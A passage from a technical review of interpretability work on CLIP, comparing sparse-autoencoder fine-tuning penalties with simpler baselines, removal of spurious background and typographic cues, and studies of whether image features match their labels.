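On the four shifted sets, SAE-FT was on average 5.5 points more accurate than plain fine-tuning. The squared-distance penalty, which doesn't use features, gained 5.4 points, as did a penalty based on 16 principal components. The 0.1-point difference is no larger than the standard deviation across three runs of SAE-FT. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, an older method that adds no penalty, came within 0.2 points of SAE-FT.

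Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from keeping activations close to the original ones, and it doesn't seem to matter much whether the penalty treats some directions as meaningful. Morelli and colleagues call SAE-FT's gain over direct penalties marginal. On four further datasets that the fine-tuning hadn't covered, SAE-FT and the squared-distance penalty both scored 87.8%, compared with 86.7% for the original CLIP.

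SAE-FT is also harder to set up well than the simpler penalty. With four SAEs that had other dictionary sizes or numbers of active features, average accuracy on the shifted sets fell to between 60.7% and 62.4%, well below the simpler penalty's accuracy. The researchers didn't readjust the penalty strength for each SAE, so the true difference may be smaller.

The SAE-FT paper argues that the method's main advantage is control over what changes. SAE-FT kept 78% of each picture's active features, compared with 67% for the squared-distance penalty, and shifted more weight to features that point towards the right class. That could help a developer who wants to check what fine-tuning did. But the original SAE explains the activations about equally well after either method, leaving 25% and 23% of the variance unexplained, so a developer could use the simple penalty and inspect the result with an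 SAE.

The strongest evidence for an effect on accuracy comes from iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras. Its test includes cameras that were not in the training data. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over species so that rare ones count as much as common ones. On the new cameras, SAE-FT scored 38.1 (standard deviation 1.6 over three runs), compared with 35.6 for plain fine-tuning, 34.7 for the squared-distance penalty and 11.0 for the original CLIP.

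Morelli and colleagues suggest that staying close to the original model hurts when that model is so poor at the task, and that SAE-FT leaves more room to adapt. This is plausible, since the squared-distance penalty did slightly worse than no penalty. However, the original CLIP was also poor at classifying satellite images, with 18.7% accuracy on the worst group, and there the two penalties tied at 42.8%. A gap of 3.4 on one dataset, with no spread reported for the simpler method, is suggestive at best. Repeating the experiment with a dictionary of random directions, like the random-network controls described earlier, would show whether the learned features matter.

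*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller changes from fine-tuning CLIP on flowers, pets and birds. In the last four layers, the directions along which attention heads write their output hardly moved, so fine-tuning seemed mostly to reweight existing directions. Both results can be right, because small changes in many heads can add up to a large change in the final activation, and because ImageNet is a much bigger training set than any of these three.

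### Removing spurious cues from CLIP

Preserving features does not help if some of them are spurious cues. The standard test is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A classifier that relies on the background will misclassify waterbirds on land, so researchers report accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tried to remove such cues without fine-tuning. They trained SAEs with 49,152 features on the layers of a small CLIP model. To find features for a cue, they picked those whose average activation was higher, by some threshold, on training pictures with the cue than on those without it. They then set these features to zero while CLIP classified new pictures.

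They chose the threshold on validation data in two ways. The strict rule looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. The relaxed rule put the worst group first and let accuracy elsewhere fall by up to 4%. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to classify gender and the spurious cue was blond hair. The table gives worst-group accuracy, taking the best layer in each case:

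| What the researchers ablated | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8% | 77.8% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Selected SAE features | 81.1% | 86.7% | 24.6% | 36.6% |
| Selected neurons | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Random SAE features | 77.8% | 78.9% | 22.4% | 22.6% |

The controls show that the choice of features matters and that SAE features separate the cue better than neurons do, but the improvements are small. The CelebA figures are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the worst group has 180 portraits, so the strict gain would be about six portraits. These figures are also the best on the test pictures across 12 layers and up to five kinds of SAE, whereas each layer had only one set of neurons. On Waterbirds, even 36.6% is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

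The method needs a label for the cue on every training picture, and a developer who has such labels can use them in other ways. *Whitening*, which can help without them, rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction and doesn't try to identify a concept. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that whitening activations before training a linear probe raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. This gain isn't directly comparable to the one for zero-shot CLIP, because the probe was trained on Waterbirds labels and CLIP wasn't.

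A more successful edit starts from CLIP's weights instead of its activations. An attention head multiplies each token's activation by a matrix W before passing it on. Gentile and colleagues split this matrix into 64 parts,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ.

Each part measures how far the token lies along a direction uᵢ and writes the result along another direction vᵢ, with strength σᵢ. Because CLIP puts pictures and text in the same space, the researchers could describe each vᵢ as a mixture of a few phrases. One mixture contained "ocean beach", "surf culture" and three phrases about California. The researchers used a language model to select the parts whose descriptions concerned backgrounds, then set those parts' strengths to zero.

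Removing the selected parts raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 45.1%. An earlier method that removes whole heads reached 68.0%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on dividing heads into smaller parts. The edit needed no images or labels, and it is among the clearest cases in which reading a description of a model's internals led to a repair. It resembles the removal of gender features from a language model's classifier, except that here nobody has shown that deleting words would work as well.

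The same procedure worked much less well on other problems. When the researchers tried to stop CLIP from retrieving unsafe pictures in response to unsafe text, the share of searches that returned the right safe picture in the top ten results rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%. A version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned for this purpose reached 46.3%.

Training on better pictures is also a strong competitor on Waterbirds. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) started from the observation that CLIP's activation for a scene is roughly the sum of one for the object and one for the background. They pasted each cut-out bird onto many random backgrounds and averaged the activations, so that the differences between backgrounds cancelled out. They then fine-tuned the encoder to produce this average for the bird on any background. A linear classifier on the new encoder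 had a worst-group accuracy above 90%, even when every bird in the classifier's training data had the expected background.

The method did better than a control trained on the same composite pictures with class labels, so the extra pictures don't explain the whole gain. Knowing how CLIP combines objects and backgrounds seems to have helped. But Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds on pasted backgrounds, so the training pictures closely resembled the test. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced the averages with two arbitrary directions, one for each class, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on a synthetic task but fell as low as 11.7% on real photographs. A high score on composite pictures is therefore weak evidence of a high score on real photographs. The full method did transfer to real photographs of animals and vehicles.

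### Words written on objects

CLIP also uses words in an image as a cue, because it learned to read. If someone writes "tiger" across a photograph of something else, CLIP may classify it as a tiger. Joseph and colleagues looked for features that were more active on ImageNet pictures with words added, and set 495 of them to zero. On three sets of images with misleading words, accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 points. An existing defence, which adds a trained token to the class descriptions, scored 73%, 66% and 83% on the same sets. The two defences are about equally effective, and combining them helped only on the third set, where accuracy reached 88%.

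In November 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues reported a stronger result by working with attention heads in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They trained a sparse dictionary for each head and looked for heads whose features respond to writing, using two measures that need no class labels. The first compares the pictures that activate a feature to see how similar they are. Pictures that activate a cat feature look alike, while those for a word feature may have only the word in common. The second measure adds text to a picture and calculates how much the patches containing the text contribute to the feature.

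The researchers then reduced the attention that these heads pay to the picture's patches. Across five versions of CLIP and four sets of attacks, accuracy improved by up to 46.9%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 1%. In a refined version, they suppress a head only when its output is unusually large for a picture without text:

(size of the head's output − usual size) / standard deviation > θ.

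This brought the drop in performance on ordinary pictures close to zero. The intervention fits the problem well because the unwanted ability is concentrated in a few attention heads. It would presumably make CLIP worse at reading signs, so it suits only users who don't need that ability.

### Do image features mean what their labels say?

SAE-FT doesn't use feature labels, so the penalty is the same whether feature 1898 responds to pirate ships or just to black flags. A wrong label would mislead a developer who reads the changes to find out what fine-tuning did, but it wouldn't affect the model's accuracy. A wrong description could affect accuracy when cues are removed by description, because the descriptions determine what to remove.

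A feature's label can name the right subject but leave out what the feature responds to. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out that a CLIP feature labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to fur. Only the fur feature would be active on a fur rug. To help tell such features apart, they take two slightly offset crops of a picture and compare where the feature is active in the area they share. The activation stays in the same place if the feature depends on local detail, and tends to move if it draws on the whole scene.

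Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested whether people understand image features. They trained SAEs on six vision models and showed each participant the pictures that most activated a feature, with heat maps of where it was active. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture. Others described the feature in words, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions matched the pictures and how much different people agreed. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

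The design avoids a flaw in earlier studies, which asked people to choose between two pictures. When the researchers repeated such a test with example pictures that carried almost no information about the feature, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another. They could apparently work out the answer by elimination, more easily for the first model than for the second.

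In the new test, the chance score for clicking is 50. An ordinary classifier trained on labelled pictures scored 86. The four foundation models of the same size scored 79.7 (CLIP), 79.6 (DINOv3), 71.4 (SigLIP) and 71 (DINOv2). They also scored lower than the classifier on both measures of description. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these were among the least well understood, which shows that people can be confident about features they misunderstand.

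All the pictures came from ImageNet, which may favour a model trained to sort pictures into categories. Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to show that. With so few models, even a correlation of −0.77 was not statistically significant. The finding that features confined to a small part of the picture are easier to understand rests on the same six models, though the correlation is stronger (0.91 for clicking).

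Automatic tests give a less encouraging result. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, published in September, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted a method for grading language-model features to work on images. They divided each image into 16 patches and had a separate model caption each one. A language model then used the captions to describe each feature and predict its activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

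Across 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset, the SAEs explained 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations, but the average score was only between 0.02 and 0.43. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even when descriptions of its features predict them poorly. The low scores may be partly due to the captions, which lose visual detail. The captions do carry some information, because shuffling them reduced the score in one setting from 0.35 to about zero. In a study with 16 people, human and automatic scores for 14 pictures correlated at 0.62, but the pictures involved only two features and the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

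Chiaburu and colleagues also found that common measures of interpretability mostly don't agree with one another, which makes it hard to say when a model has become more interpretable. For example, in *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a version of CLIP whose outputs are sparse from the start. It was as accurate as an ordinary version on ImageNet and five shifted sets (75.6% against 75.1% on average), whereas running another CLIP model on activations rebuilt by an SAE lowered accuracy by about a point. Its features also scored higher than SAE features on "clarity", the average similarity of the pictures that activate a feature. But the text-reading heads had unusually low clarity scores. A feature that responds to one written word has a very simple meaning, yet its clarity score would place it among the hardest to interpret.
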